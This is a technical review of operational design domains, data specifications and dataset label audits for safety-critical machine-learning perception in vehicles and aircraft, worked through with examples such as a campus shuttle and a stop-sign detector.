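ISO 34503 distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will be used. If that place is a town that gets snow every January, the target domain includes snow even if the ODD excludes it. Developers must provide a fallback, such as a safe stop, for conditions in the target domain that fall outside the ODD.

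In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which a whole AI-based system should work, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those in which a learned component should. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the latter term came from the car industry and that EASA extended it to individual AI components. In ISO 34503, however, "operational domain" can mean any set of operating conditions, including artificial ones for testing. Even within the car industry, people use these terms loosely. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported in 2026 that Andreas Richter, an engineering manager at Volkswagen, had asked colleagues to agree on what "ODD" and "service area" mean.

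The aviation split would be useful for cars too. A car's ODD might give rain in millimetres per hour, but its pedestrian detector receives only pixels, so the detector's own domain needs limits on brightness, blur and how small a person can appear in the image. This domain may be wider than the car's in some respects, because the detector also has to cope with a dirty lens, which is not a road condition. It may be narrower in others, such as when radar takes over in fog. If the whole car has only one ODD, developers don't have to write down how the car's limits translate into limits for the detector.

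### A specification for a campus shuttle

Suppose a university wants a small driverless shuttle. A short restrictive ODD might look like this:

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Minor roads and shared space on the campus |
| Scenery | Surface condition | Dry or wet |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 7.6 mm per hour, averaged over one minute |
| Environment | Light | At least 10 lux |
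| Dynamic | Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and cars |
| Dynamic | Shuttle speed | Up to 30 km/h |

The engineers add two rules. In any rain, the shuttle must not exceed 15 km/h. It must not run at all in more than 2.5 mm of rain per hour when the light is below 2,000 lux. A computer can check the whole specification as one logical expression:

```
inside = road in {campus_minor, campus_shared}
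     and surface in {dry, wet}
     and 0 <= rain <= 7.6
     and light >= 10
     and road_users subset_of {pedestrian, cyclist, car}
     and 0 <= speed <= 30
     and (rain == 0 or speed <= 15)
     and not (rain > 2.5 and light < 2000)
```

On a wet evening with 4 mm of rain per hour, 500 lux and a speed of 10 km/h, every value is in its permitted range, but the last line of the expression makes the result "outside". Writing the expression also exposes some oddities. Animals aren't listed, so a squirrel on the path puts the shuttle outside its ODD. No line connects rain to the road surface, so the expression allows steady rain on a dry road.

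*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that turns a readable ODD file into this kind of logic and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver can check whether a particular situation satisfies the ODD. It can also check whether any situation does; if none does, the ODD contradicts itself. In the paper's example, a parking assistant requires a space longer than 12 metres on a curve. The ODD excludes a puddle or snow on the ground if the space is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The solver correctly rejected a 13-metre space on a snowy shoulder.

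The same formula would allow an icy shoulder, because it excludes only two surface conditions by name. The consistency check would not find this omission, since many situations still satisfy the formula. An engineer would have to think of ice and ask about it.

### What a formal language leaves vague

Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO hierarchy as a set of templates in Pkl, Apple's language for configuring software. The templates fix the attributes, their types and their ranges, and engineers fill in the values for a particular vehicle. For example, they must choose left-hand or right-hand travel and keep the speed limit at or below 30. When the researchers entered 31, Pkl returned an error message with the line number of the broken rule instead of an ODD. Engineers can also reuse parts of a template for other vehicles and export the result as a tree diagram for reviewers who don't read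 code.

The researchers judged their work against eight criteria of their own. It fully met five and only partly met the other three, which cover human readability, managing safety requirements and support for testing. They consider translating between the standard and the Pkl file the hard part. The file does not refer directly to the standard's definitions, so someone has to make sure each attribute keeps its meaning.

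Their example file omits information that a reader needs to interpret it. It gives a speed limit of 15.0 without a unit, so the check would treat 15 km/h and 15 mph alike. It permits clear lane markings and rules out blurred ones, but doesn't specify how worn a line must be to count as blurred. The template also supplies a default lane width of 2.7 if an engineer doesn't set one, and a reviewer of the exported file can't tell whether anyone considered that number.

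A shared format would let different companies' tools read the same ODD. ASAM (2025), an industry standards body, released one called OpenODD, which works with several file types but doesn't define "blurred" either.

### Deriving the domain from data

Experts normally write an ODD early in a project, before much data exists. They can explain the reason for each limit, but they struggle with relationships among many variables, such as how a safe landing speed depends on wind and visibility. Christensen and colleagues instead derive the boundary from recorded operating conditions.

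Their method treats each record as a point, with one coordinate for each variable. Every record xᵢ gives a score to any new condition x, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ)

Here k runs over the variables, and σᵢₖ controls how far the record's influence reaches along each one. Records with close neighbours get a wide reach and isolated records a narrow one, since a lone record says little about its surroundings. The method then combines the scores:

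α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − αᵢ(x))

If two records each give a condition a score of 0.5, its combined score is 0.75. The condition is inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers hold back some records and choose a value that should exclude no more than, say, 10% of future records from the same source. If they also have examples of conditions outside the ODD, they reduce the distance over which nearby records affect the score until those examples score low enough.

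The first tests used artificial domains with known boundaries. With 1,000 records from a banana-shaped region, the overlap between the derived and true regions was 78% of their combined area. For the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every record, the figure was only 34% because the hull filled in the curve of the banana. A Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model, ranked points slightly better than the new method on all five test shapes. The main argument for the new method is therefore that it is reproducible, since the same records give the same boundary in any order.

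The larger test used aircraft collision avoidance, for which earlier researchers had already specified the domain. For the vertical part of the system, the method built an ODD from 622,110 states observed in previous experiments. Christensen and colleagues then checked it on a million test points. More than 99% of the test points inside this ODD were also inside the specified domain. But with the threshold set for 10% exclusion, the ODD included only 59% of the test points in the specified domain. For the horizontal part, the figure was 46%.

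These losses are much larger than 10% because the 10% limit applies to new records from the same source as the old ones, but the test points were spread more widely. The recorded flights had never visited large parts of the specified domain.

Where data are sparse, "outside" means that nobody has recorded a similar condition, not that the condition is dangerous. The boundary also depends on which records the team happens to have. When the researchers built regions from different random sets of 100 records, pairs of regions overlapped by less than 80% on average. With 3,000 records, the overlap was about 96%.

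In another test, they removed records in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. The method then wrongly included only 4% of held-out points from that region, compared with 55% for the convex hull. This is a good result if the region should be excluded, but if a real dataset lacked near misses only because they are rare, the method would exclude the situations that a collision avoidance system is meant to handle.

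Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite error is also possible, because unsafe conditions stay inside the ODD if they are common in the records. They present the derived ODD as one piece of evidence for a safety case and a supplement to expert judgement. It is probably most useful when compared with an ODD written by experts, because the comparison shows which conditions the experts permit but the dataset doesn't cover, and those are the ones to collect data on next. A derived ODD is weak evidence that the dataset is complete, since the team drew the boundary around that dataset.

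### Omissions, unmeasurable conditions and bad combinations

ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or event where the vehicle operates. The hierarchy of attributes also keeps growing. Khastgir's version mentions air temperature only as an optional extra, while ISO 34503 gives it its own heading. BSI says the later guide adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. A restrictive definition excludes any value that isn't listed for an attribute, but it sets no limits on an attribute that was left out entirely. For example, the shuttle's ODD doesn't mention smoke, so the shuttle could drive through smoke from a campus bonfire and still be within its ODD.

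One reply is that an ODD can be good enough without being complete. Skoglund and colleagues describe developers as leaving out improbable situations once the risk from those omissions is low enough. This is sensible in principle, but developers can't easily estimate the risk from conditions they haven't thought of.

Operating domain attributes can be chosen more systematically by starting from risk. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, the failure to detect an obstacle, and trace the events around it, from the presence of an object to its detection and the braking that should follow. They then identify the conditions that affect each event. Fog, rain and the angle of the sun affect detection, while snow or gravel affects braking.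 Finally, they give the attributes units and bands, such as five levels of fog, the worst of which means visibility below 60 metres.

A reviewer can now see why each attribute is in the ODD in terms of the harm it could contribute to. Flaws in the hazard analysis will still carry over to the list of attributes.

Some attributes are easy to list but hard for a vehicle to measure. Khastgir warns that rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a weather station may report 5 mm per hour while the shuttle is in much heavier rain. Khastgir also defines snowfall by how far a person can see, which may not reflect how snow affects a sensor that uses other wavelengths. Engineers can instead set the limit on something the vehicle measures, such as the share of laser pulses that return to it. They can also ask a human dispatcher to watch the weather, or leave a margin. If rain at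 the shuttle can be twice the station's average, a limit of 7.6 mm per hour at the shuttle requires a limit of 3.8 mm per hour at the station. Detecting at run time that a vehicle has left its ODD is a separate research field.

Conditions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. The shuttle's ODD permits wet roads and places no limit on low sun, but the glare from both could hide a pedestrian. Khastgir tells developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with strong wind, and ISO's conditional statements let them exclude the dangerous ones they know about. There are far too many combinations for experts to review each one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that ODDs are too complex for tree-like structures and need more general models.

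Simulation can suggest combinations of conditions that nobody thought of. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on simulated runs of the parking car. The resulting rules combine light, fog, sun angle, speed and rain, and some of them look wrong. One rule puts the car outside its ODD above about 44 km/h, but another puts it inside above about 57 km/h if there is little rain, so at 60 km/h both can apply. If the fog figures mean visibility in metres, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the rules for heavier rain accept thicker fog and reject clearer air. These rules may reflect quirks of the simulated runs rather than real limits. A solver could find the contradiction over speed, but an engineer would have to notice the problem with fog.

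### What the specification adds to a safety case

An ODD defines the conditions under which a safety claim applies. A claim such as "the detector finds 93% of pedestrians" is hard to test unless it specifies where and when. Given the ODD, a reviewer can ask for results from any permitted condition and reject an argument that relies on easier conditions. ISO also recommends testing outside the ODD to make sure that nobody can misuse the vehicle there.

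The ODD also lets a team measure a dataset's coverage as the share of ODD conditions it includes. If the ODD contains 60 conditions and the dataset includes 45 of them, coverage is 75%. The team could raise this to 100% by collecting the missing data or by removing the 15 missing conditions from the ODD. Removing them is legitimate if the operator will keep the vehicle out of those conditions, so a reviewer should check earlier versions of the ODD and ask how the operator enforces each exclusion.

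Specifying an operational design domain (ODD) does not show that the vehicle performs well inside it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the ODD from the smaller region that a model has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the car may fail to recognise the sign if the training data had only a few examples. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, add that an ODD defines where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. For example, a shuttle's ODD can include cyclists even if the shuttle's detector misses every one of them.

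## From a safety requirement to a data specification

An operational design domain can permit fog without specifying how well a detector must work in it. Developers also need measurable requirements for the model and a data specification, which is a written description of what the training and test data must be like. Paterson and colleagues work through both for a driverless car that has to recognise stop signs. Because their example records every step, a reader can see that several requirements do not follow from the ones before them.

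### Three requirements for a stop-sign detector

The derivation starts with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Engineers divide this by the number of stop signs the car will meet, which gives an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so they then work out how many of those frames need a correct detection. The distance at which detection must start comes from the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. The result is three safety requirements:

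- **SR1:** the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 exists because a car that stops for an advertising board may get hit from behind. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, SR2 allows almost 18 false signs a minute. That rate is tolerable only if the tracker, which processes the detector's output, ignores signs that appear for only a frame or two.

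The 95% in SR1 could apply to each sign separately or to all frames pooled together. A car at 50 km/h takes 5.8 seconds to cover 80 metres and captures about 173 frames on the way. Under the first reading, the detector can miss a sign in about eight of those frames and still give the car plenty of chances to stop. Under the second, a detector that misses one sign in twenty completely also passes, and the car drives through those junctions without stopping. The words "any stop sign" suggest the first reading, but a tester who adds up the frames in a dataset is testing the second.

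### What average precision hides

Paterson and colleagues next replace the three requirements with one for the model, MLR1, which requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. A second requirement, MLR2, extends this to a list of weather, light and road conditions.

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the car acts only on boxes that score above some threshold. To calculate average precision, testers lower the threshold step by step and record two quantities. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its accepted boxes that are real signs. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the labelled box (the area they share, divided by the total area they cover) is high enough, often at least 0.5. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

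AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

The "mean" is usually an average over classes of object, and sometimes over several overlap thresholds too.

Suppose a detector never reports a false sign and finds 90% of the real ones, but cannot find the other 10% at any threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and counts as 0 after that, so its average precision is 0.90. It meets MLR1 exactly while missing twice as many signs as SR1 allows. Raising the limit to 0.95 would exclude this detector but would not guarantee the recall SR1 requires at the threshold the car uses, because engineers who choose a high threshold to avoid false alarms could still end up with a recall of 80%.

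Averaging over classes can hide far worse performance. MLR1 covers only stop signs, but a team might easily report one mean for a detector that recognises 43 kinds of sign. If the other 42 each had an average precision of 0.92, the figure for stop signs could be 0.06 and the mean would still be 0.90.

Precision is also a poor guide to SR2, because it depends on what share of the test images contain a sign. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 frames from a drive show a stop sign, and the detector finds the sign in 950 of them but reports false signs in 980 of the other frames. The detector meets SR2, but its precision is only 49%. Measuring SR2 requires frames without a stop sign, so a test set in which every image shows one can't be used.

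The overlap test is no better matched to SR3. A sign 75 cm wide and 80 metres away appears about 9.4 pixels wide in an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the detector's box is one pixel too small in each dimension, the overlap is still 0.80, which would normally count as correct. But a car that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the sign nearly 10 metres too far away. For sideways errors, the test is stricter than SR3, since a shift of 25 cm reduces the overlap to 0.5.

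Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must justify the threshold. They suggest calculating distances from the images and showing that an overlap bad enough to violate the model requirement also violates SR3. That would show that the model requirement is no stricter than necessary, but the safety case needs to show the converse, that any detector that violates SR3 also violates the model requirement. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned that relying too much on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways.

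It would be safer to specify each concern separately, at the confidence threshold that the car will use:

| Concern | Requirement on the model |
|---|---|
| Missed signs | Detect each individual sign in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres, with a limit on consecutive misses |
| False signs | Report a false sign in under 1% of frames that have no relevant stop sign, with a limit on how long one can persist |
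| Position | Keep the error within 1.2 metres on the ground, both along and across the road |
| Conditions | Meet the three limits above in every listed condition |

The last row removes an ambiguity in MLR2, which could mean 0.90 in each condition or 0.90 on average. A detector that scores 0.95 in the easiest 80% of conditions and 0.70 in the rest averages 0.90. Such differences between conditions are to be expected. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four detectors on artificially degraded photographs, and all four got steadily worse as the degradation increased. Perhaps no detector can reach the limit for a damaged, half-hidden sign in thick fog. In that case the car has to slow down or stay off the road in those conditions, however well the detector performs on sunny days.

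### Four properties and five data requirements

The data also have to meet requirements under the four AMLAS headings of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevance includes a match with the machine as well as with its environment, accuracy includes errors that collection or processing introduces, and balance can apply to any feature that matters, not only to classes. For the stop-sign detector, the four headings become five data requirements:

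| Property | Requirement | How the team says it met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | It used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | DR2: all road signs shown are ones found on UK roads | It used German images, to be checked for irrelevant signs and filtered |
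| Accuracy | DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | It trained the labellers and checked a random sample |
| Balance | DR4: there are equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code | It merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | DR5: there are samples for each viable combination of listed conditions | It added synthetic images of heavy rain |

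All of these checks can pass even when the data lack the property. Two cameras with the same resolution can differ in how they handle glare, which is one of the listed conditions, or be mounted at different heights on the vehicle. A better check would be to film the same signs with both cameras and compare the detector's results. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) is stricter and recommends validating the system on data from the actual equipment.

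Filtering the German images removes signs that don't exist in Britain, but the remaining signs are still on the right-hand side of the road, because Germans drive on the right. A detector trained on these images may learn to associate signs with that side. The images would still satisfy DR2, which only concerns which signs appear.

DR3 needs an upper limit on the size of the box, because a box drawn around the entire image contains the whole stop sign. It also doesn't cover signs that a labeller missed completely. Training labellers helps only if it covers the right task, and the paper describes training them to label partly hidden vehicles, although the requirement is about signs. For labels that need judgement, the specification should also set out how to settle disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists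 settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

Merging the wildlife warnings makes the class counts equal only because the team no longer counts each type of warning separately. If the merged class has 1,000 images and 990 of them show deer, the detector may not recognise a warning about any other animal. That might do little harm if the car responds to all wildlife warnings in the same way, but merging stop signs with give-way signs would be dangerous. By merging classes, the team has replaced DR4 with an easier requirement, and it should say so in the safety case.

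A dataset with classes of equal size can still be imbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues mention a dataset for predicting kidney failure in which 93.6% of the patients were men. Similarly, a team could have 1,000 images of stop signs and 1,000 of give-way signs, with all the foggy images showing give-way signs.

Synthetic rain raises doubts about completeness and relevance. Software can draw streaks across a dry scene without adding spray, reflections from the road or drops on the lens. The dataset then appears to have enough images of heavy rain, but the detector has learned to handle drawn streaks rather than real rain. The team could test for this by keeping some real images of heavy rain out of training and comparing the detector's miss rate on them with its miss rate on synthetic rain.

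### Counting combinations of conditions

The robustness requirement lists six features. Rain and fog each have four levels (none, low, medium and high), and glare has four settings (none, or an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees). Ambient light can be normal, bright or dark. The sign can be unobscured, 10% obscured or 50% obscured, and its damage can be none, minor or severe. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or cells, for stop signs alone. With 43 classes of sign, there would be 74,304 cells.

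DR5 requires every viable combination of feature levels, but the team checked the features one at a time, which is how they noticed the shortage of heavy rain. Four images are enough to show every level of every feature, so a dataset could pass that check with no images for 1,724 combinations. The table shows how the minimum number of images grows with stricter coverage.

| What the dataset must include | Number to cover | Fewest images that could be enough |
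|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 21 | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 183 | at least 16 |
| Every set of three values | 847 | at least 64 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 1,728 |

The minimum is 16 because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs of levels and each image can show only one pair. These figures count a cell as covered if one image shows it, but one image is far too few to estimate how often the detector fails in that cell.

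Covering only pairs of values greatly reduces the number of images needed. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that the European aviation regulator EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in its guidance. However, a dataset can cover every pair and still miss a dangerous combination of three values. For example, it can contain a half-hidden sign in thick fog, a half-hidden sign in the dark and an unobscured sign in both conditions, but no half-hidden sign in both. Fog, light and obscuration have 36 combinations, so 16 images must miss at least 20 of them. Across all six features, 16 images miss at least 527 of the 847 sets of three values.

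Pairwise coverage is a reasonable minimum, to which a team can add random samples and the larger combinations it identified in its hazard analysis. The usual argument for pairwise coverage is that most failures involve only a few factors. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), testing combinations of two to four inputs can find more than 90% of software failures. That figure comes from studies of general software and relies partly on three- and four-way tests, so it doesn't justify stopping at pairs for a neural network. A program often fails because a few specific conditions in its code are true together, whereas a detector may fail because slight blur, slight rain and slightly poor light each weaken the same signal. *TestifAI* (2026), which deals with combined image degradations, describes the dominance of low-order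 interactions as an assumption of its method.

Image generators make it easier to fill the empty cells. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) uses text-to-image models to produce pictures of each combination, or can cover only a selection when there are too many. These pictures may reveal a weakness, but the objection to the synthetic rain also applies to good results on them.

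The choice of levels can also hide gaps in the data. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) describes the assumption behind any such division, which is that the test result does not depend on which value within a range the tester chooses. This is hard to believe when "high" rain runs from 7.6 to 50 mm per hour, as it does in one taxonomy of operating conditions. The obscuration levels jump from 10% to 50%, so the data need not include a sign that is 30% hidden.

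Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured a gap of this kind in ImageNet-C, a standard set of degraded photographs with five fixed strengths for each type of degradation. For the nine types they examined, the images covered only 33% to 59% of the range from an intact picture to a completely distorted one. Testing the full range reversed the ranking of two networks for one type of noise.

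DR5 also uses the word "viable", so somebody has to decide which combinations are not viable. A team that is short of data will be tempted to label the combinations it has no data for as non-viable. Reviewers should ask for a list of the excluded combinations and the reason for each exclusion.

### Matching the proportions found in service

A dataset can include every combination but in unrealistic proportions. Wiesbrock and Großmann found that test sets designed to cover combinations did not reproduce the stated quality of an object detector. One likely reason is that these sets give rare and common situations similar weight. Wiesbrock and Großmann propose adding probabilities to the description of the operating domain.

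Stefani and colleagues call this second property representativeness. For each feature they define a target distribution P, preferably from real-world data, and compare it with the distribution Q in the dataset. They found the familiar chi-squared test unsuitable for large datasets, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as one of their measures instead:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

A value of 0 means that the two distributions match. The suggested rules of thumb are that a value below 0.05 is excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 is good and 0.5 or more is a failure. Empty categories are given a probability of one in a million to avoid dividing by zero.

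Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of the target, the dataset contains none, and everything else is in proportion. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.08, so the dataset is still rated "good". The method has a separate completeness check that should catch this. The comparison also looks at each feature separately, so if a fifth of the images should be foggy and a fifth dark, a dataset can match both figures without containing any images of fog in the dark. A pairwise check would find that gap, but it could still miss the absence of three-feature combinations, such as a half-hidden sign in dark fog. Stefani and colleagues leave the joint distribution of the features outside the scope of their method.

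### Specifying quantities and labels

A data specification can also state how much data the team needs. One example requirement in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) is that the training and validation datasets contain at least 10,000 annotated images. The test cases for it include a count of 10,000 images, which passes, and a count of 9,999, which fails. The paper bases its framework on ISO/PAS 8800, which lists more properties than AMLAS, including traceability and independence between datasets.

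Anybody can check this requirement, but it constrains the data very little. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 10,000 images in under six minutes, possibly all on one street. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe more useful parameters, such as the minimum number of different objects or traffic signs, and labels for whether an object is blocked from view, whether it is relevant and which lane it belongs to.

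Labels of this kind determine whether a team can test the safety requirements. A box and the words "stop sign" are enough to calculate average precision. To test SR1, the label must also give the distance to the sign, so that testers can identify the frames within 80 metres. It must show whether the sign applies to the car's planned path, because a sign on a motorway exit doesn't apply to cars that stay on the motorway. Each physical sign needs the same identifier in every frame, so that testers can count misses per sign. To test SR3, the label must give the sign's true position in metres. A team that leaves these details out of its labelling instructions may have to relabel everything, or may settle for whichever metric its labels support.

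*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes a data set specification that could include all of this. The attributes of each sample come from the operational design domain, and the specification can state which elements are mandatory and which rules the team should use to verify them.

### Requirements based on human perception

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human judgement to set how much fog the detector should tolerate, which can't be determined from a count or a list of levels. If a change to an image doesn't affect human judgement, it shouldn't affect the model's either.

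The researchers first needed a scale for how much a change harms an image, because the same brightening can help a dark photograph but ruin a pale one. They took an existing measure of image quality, which estimates how much visual information remains, and subtracted it from 1 to get a scale from 0 (no harmful change) to 1 (nothing left to see). About 2,000 people then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. For each of eight types of change, the researchers found the point on the scale at which human accuracy dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for artificial frost.

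This gives two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the model's accuracy on images changed by up to that amount to be no lower than on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the model's answers to stay as consistent as they do under the slightest changes. A team can test the second requirement on unlabelled images.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but on the larger photographs they lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy or less. On very small, blurry photographs, some lost up to eight points. The test is nearly impossible to pass. For one network and one type of noise, the average loss was 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that spread, even a network whose average loss was zero would have failed, because the upper confidence limit on its loss would still have been about one point. A usable requirement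 needs a margin, such as a loss of no more than half a point.

The first requirement is also relative to the model's own performance. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network passes because it gets a third of the altered images right, the same proportion as for the originals. A safety case would also need a minimum accuracy.

Shen and colleagues extended this work to 14 types of degradation and 7,718 participants. None of the networks they tested matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur, though newer networks may do better. They also found that people responded similarly to several types of noise that affected networks differently, which matters more for data specifications. If a specification has one category for "noise" because the images look the same to the people who wrote it, the team may collect only the type that the detector handles well.

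Paterson and colleagues hold the stop-sign detector to a human standard too, requiring it to be no worse at spotting signs in fog than a highly competent driver. Their proposed test increases the fog until the detector fails the model requirement. This finds the detector's limit, but comparing it with human performance would require testing drivers in the same fog. Even then, participants who glimpse a still image can't slow down, as a driver could in poor visibility. Human perception is a good basis for deciding which failures are inexcusable, but a missed sign isn't safe just because a person would have missed it as well. Hu and colleagues also tested only whether models recognise cars, and leave detectors, which must locate objects too, for later work.

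### Hard cases in the verification data

Suppose a half-hidden stop sign in dark fog appears in one of every 10,000 frames that contain a stop sign. A representative test set of 20,000 such frames would have about two examples, and the detector could miss both without visibly changing its average performance. Hawkins and colleagues point out that development data, which are meant to represent normal driving, are unlikely to contain many combinations of difficult conditions. Verification data with the same make-up will have the same gaps. Paterson and colleagues therefore add images from the extremes of each range, as well as combinations known to trouble human drivers or earlier systems. Testing on 500 images of half-hidden signs in dark fog, instead of two, would reveal a serious weakness in those conditions.

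To estimate the miss rate on the road, the team has to reweight the results from such a dataset. If condition c accounts for a share w(c) of driving and the detector misses a share m(c) of signs in it, the expected miss rate is Σw(c)m(c). A detector that misses 2% of signs in clear weather and 20% in fog would miss 11% on verification data that are half foggy. On roads where 1% of driving is in fog, it would miss about 2.2%, well within the 5% that SR1 allows if frames are pooled. Where 20% of driving is in fog, it would miss 5.6% and fail. The safety case should report the miss rate for each condition, because these rates show the problem with fog in both places and remain useful if the car moves to a new area or the estimate of how often fog occurs is wrong.

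This also means the three datasets can't share one specification. Hawkins and colleagues require all three to meet the data requirements, but Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete. Equal numbers of each sign may help during training but would limit how many difficult stop signs the verifiers could add. *Dataset Definition Standard* also requires data for evaluating operational performance to show conditions in the proportions expected in service. The team can meet that requirement with a separate representative sample or by reweighting, as long as the specification states which requirements apply to each dataset.

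## Audits of datasets and interviews with engineers

A data specification may require that every pedestrian be marked with an accurate box and that test images not resemble the training images. Researchers have checked published datasets, mostly from road vehicles, for these properties. Others have asked engineers how they write such requirements and what happens to the requirements afterwards.

### Missing and misplaced labels

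KITTI is a collection of street scenes that researchers have used since 2012 to train and compare detectors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, searched 1,497 of its images for pedestrians that the original labellers had missed. Several people drew boxes around the humans they found in each image. For each box, at least eleven people then said whether it held a real human, and at least eleven said what the person was doing. Their answers gave a probability that the box contained a pedestrian, defined as someone walking, running or standing.

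The original labels covered 896 pedestrians. The search found another 683, counting every box with a probability of at least 0.5, however small the person looked. Some of these people were in regions that KITTI marks as "don't care", where its labellers deliberately left objects unlabelled. With those regions, people under 40 pixels tall and boxes with a probability below 0.8 excluded, only 42 pedestrians were missing from the labels, and another 87 had badly placed boxes.

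The paper's headline figure is that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, counting people at least 25 pixels tall. With a minimum height of 40 pixels, the same formula gives about 13%.

The right limit depends on how fast the car drives. To a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall from about 30 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car in the emergency braking example needed 12 metres to stop once the brakes were on, so a pedestrian more than 30 metres away may not matter yet. At 80 km/h the same brakes need 31 metres, so a dataset that leaves out everyone under 40 pixels would leave out people for whom the car should already be braking.

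*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other object classes and to three more datasets: Cityscapes (street scenes), COCO and Pascal VOC (both everyday scenes). Experts looked for objects missing from the labels in 500 or 600 images from each. The table's last column gives the number of missing objects as a percentage of the original labels, including only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and that annotators clearly agreed on.

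| Dataset | Missing from original labels | Missing after relabelling | Clear, larger objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |

KITTI looks by far the worst in the first column because the experts counted objects in the "don't care" regions, but it is level with the best in the last column. In all four datasets, wrong class labels were much rarer than missing labels. The new labels are also incomplete, because the people who judged each box never saw objects that the first annotators had failed to mark.

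The choice of labels can reverse a comparison between detectors. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a description in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth of six detectors to first. Penquitt and colleagues say that rankings remained largely stable, which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC but not for KITTI. Detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned from its original labels to ignore small, distant objects, and so scored lower when the new labels included them.

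Labelling errors in the verification data are especially problematic for a safety case because testers use the labels to count misses. Suppose the verification images show 1,000 pedestrians, and the labellers overlooked 100 who were small or half hidden. The detector misses 45 of the 900 labelled people and 60 of the 100 unlabelled people. The testers report a miss rate of 5%, but the true rate is 10.5%. They also count the detector's 40 correct detections of unlabelled people as false alarms.

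### Finding label errors without relabelling everything

Thorough relabelling in the 2025 KITTI study took nearly four minutes of human work per box. Penquitt and colleagues also tried quicker methods, such as asking eleven people a single question about whether a box contained a pedestrian, and found that low-quality relabelling introduced more errors than it removed.

Software can instead flag places where a trained detector's output differs from the labels, for reviewers to check. In the same study, such tools missed up to 44% of the label errors, and up to 66% when pedestrians of any size were included. The detector was the main limit, because the software can't flag an unlabelled person whom the detector also missed. These tools may therefore be weakest for the people whom the finished model is most likely to miss.

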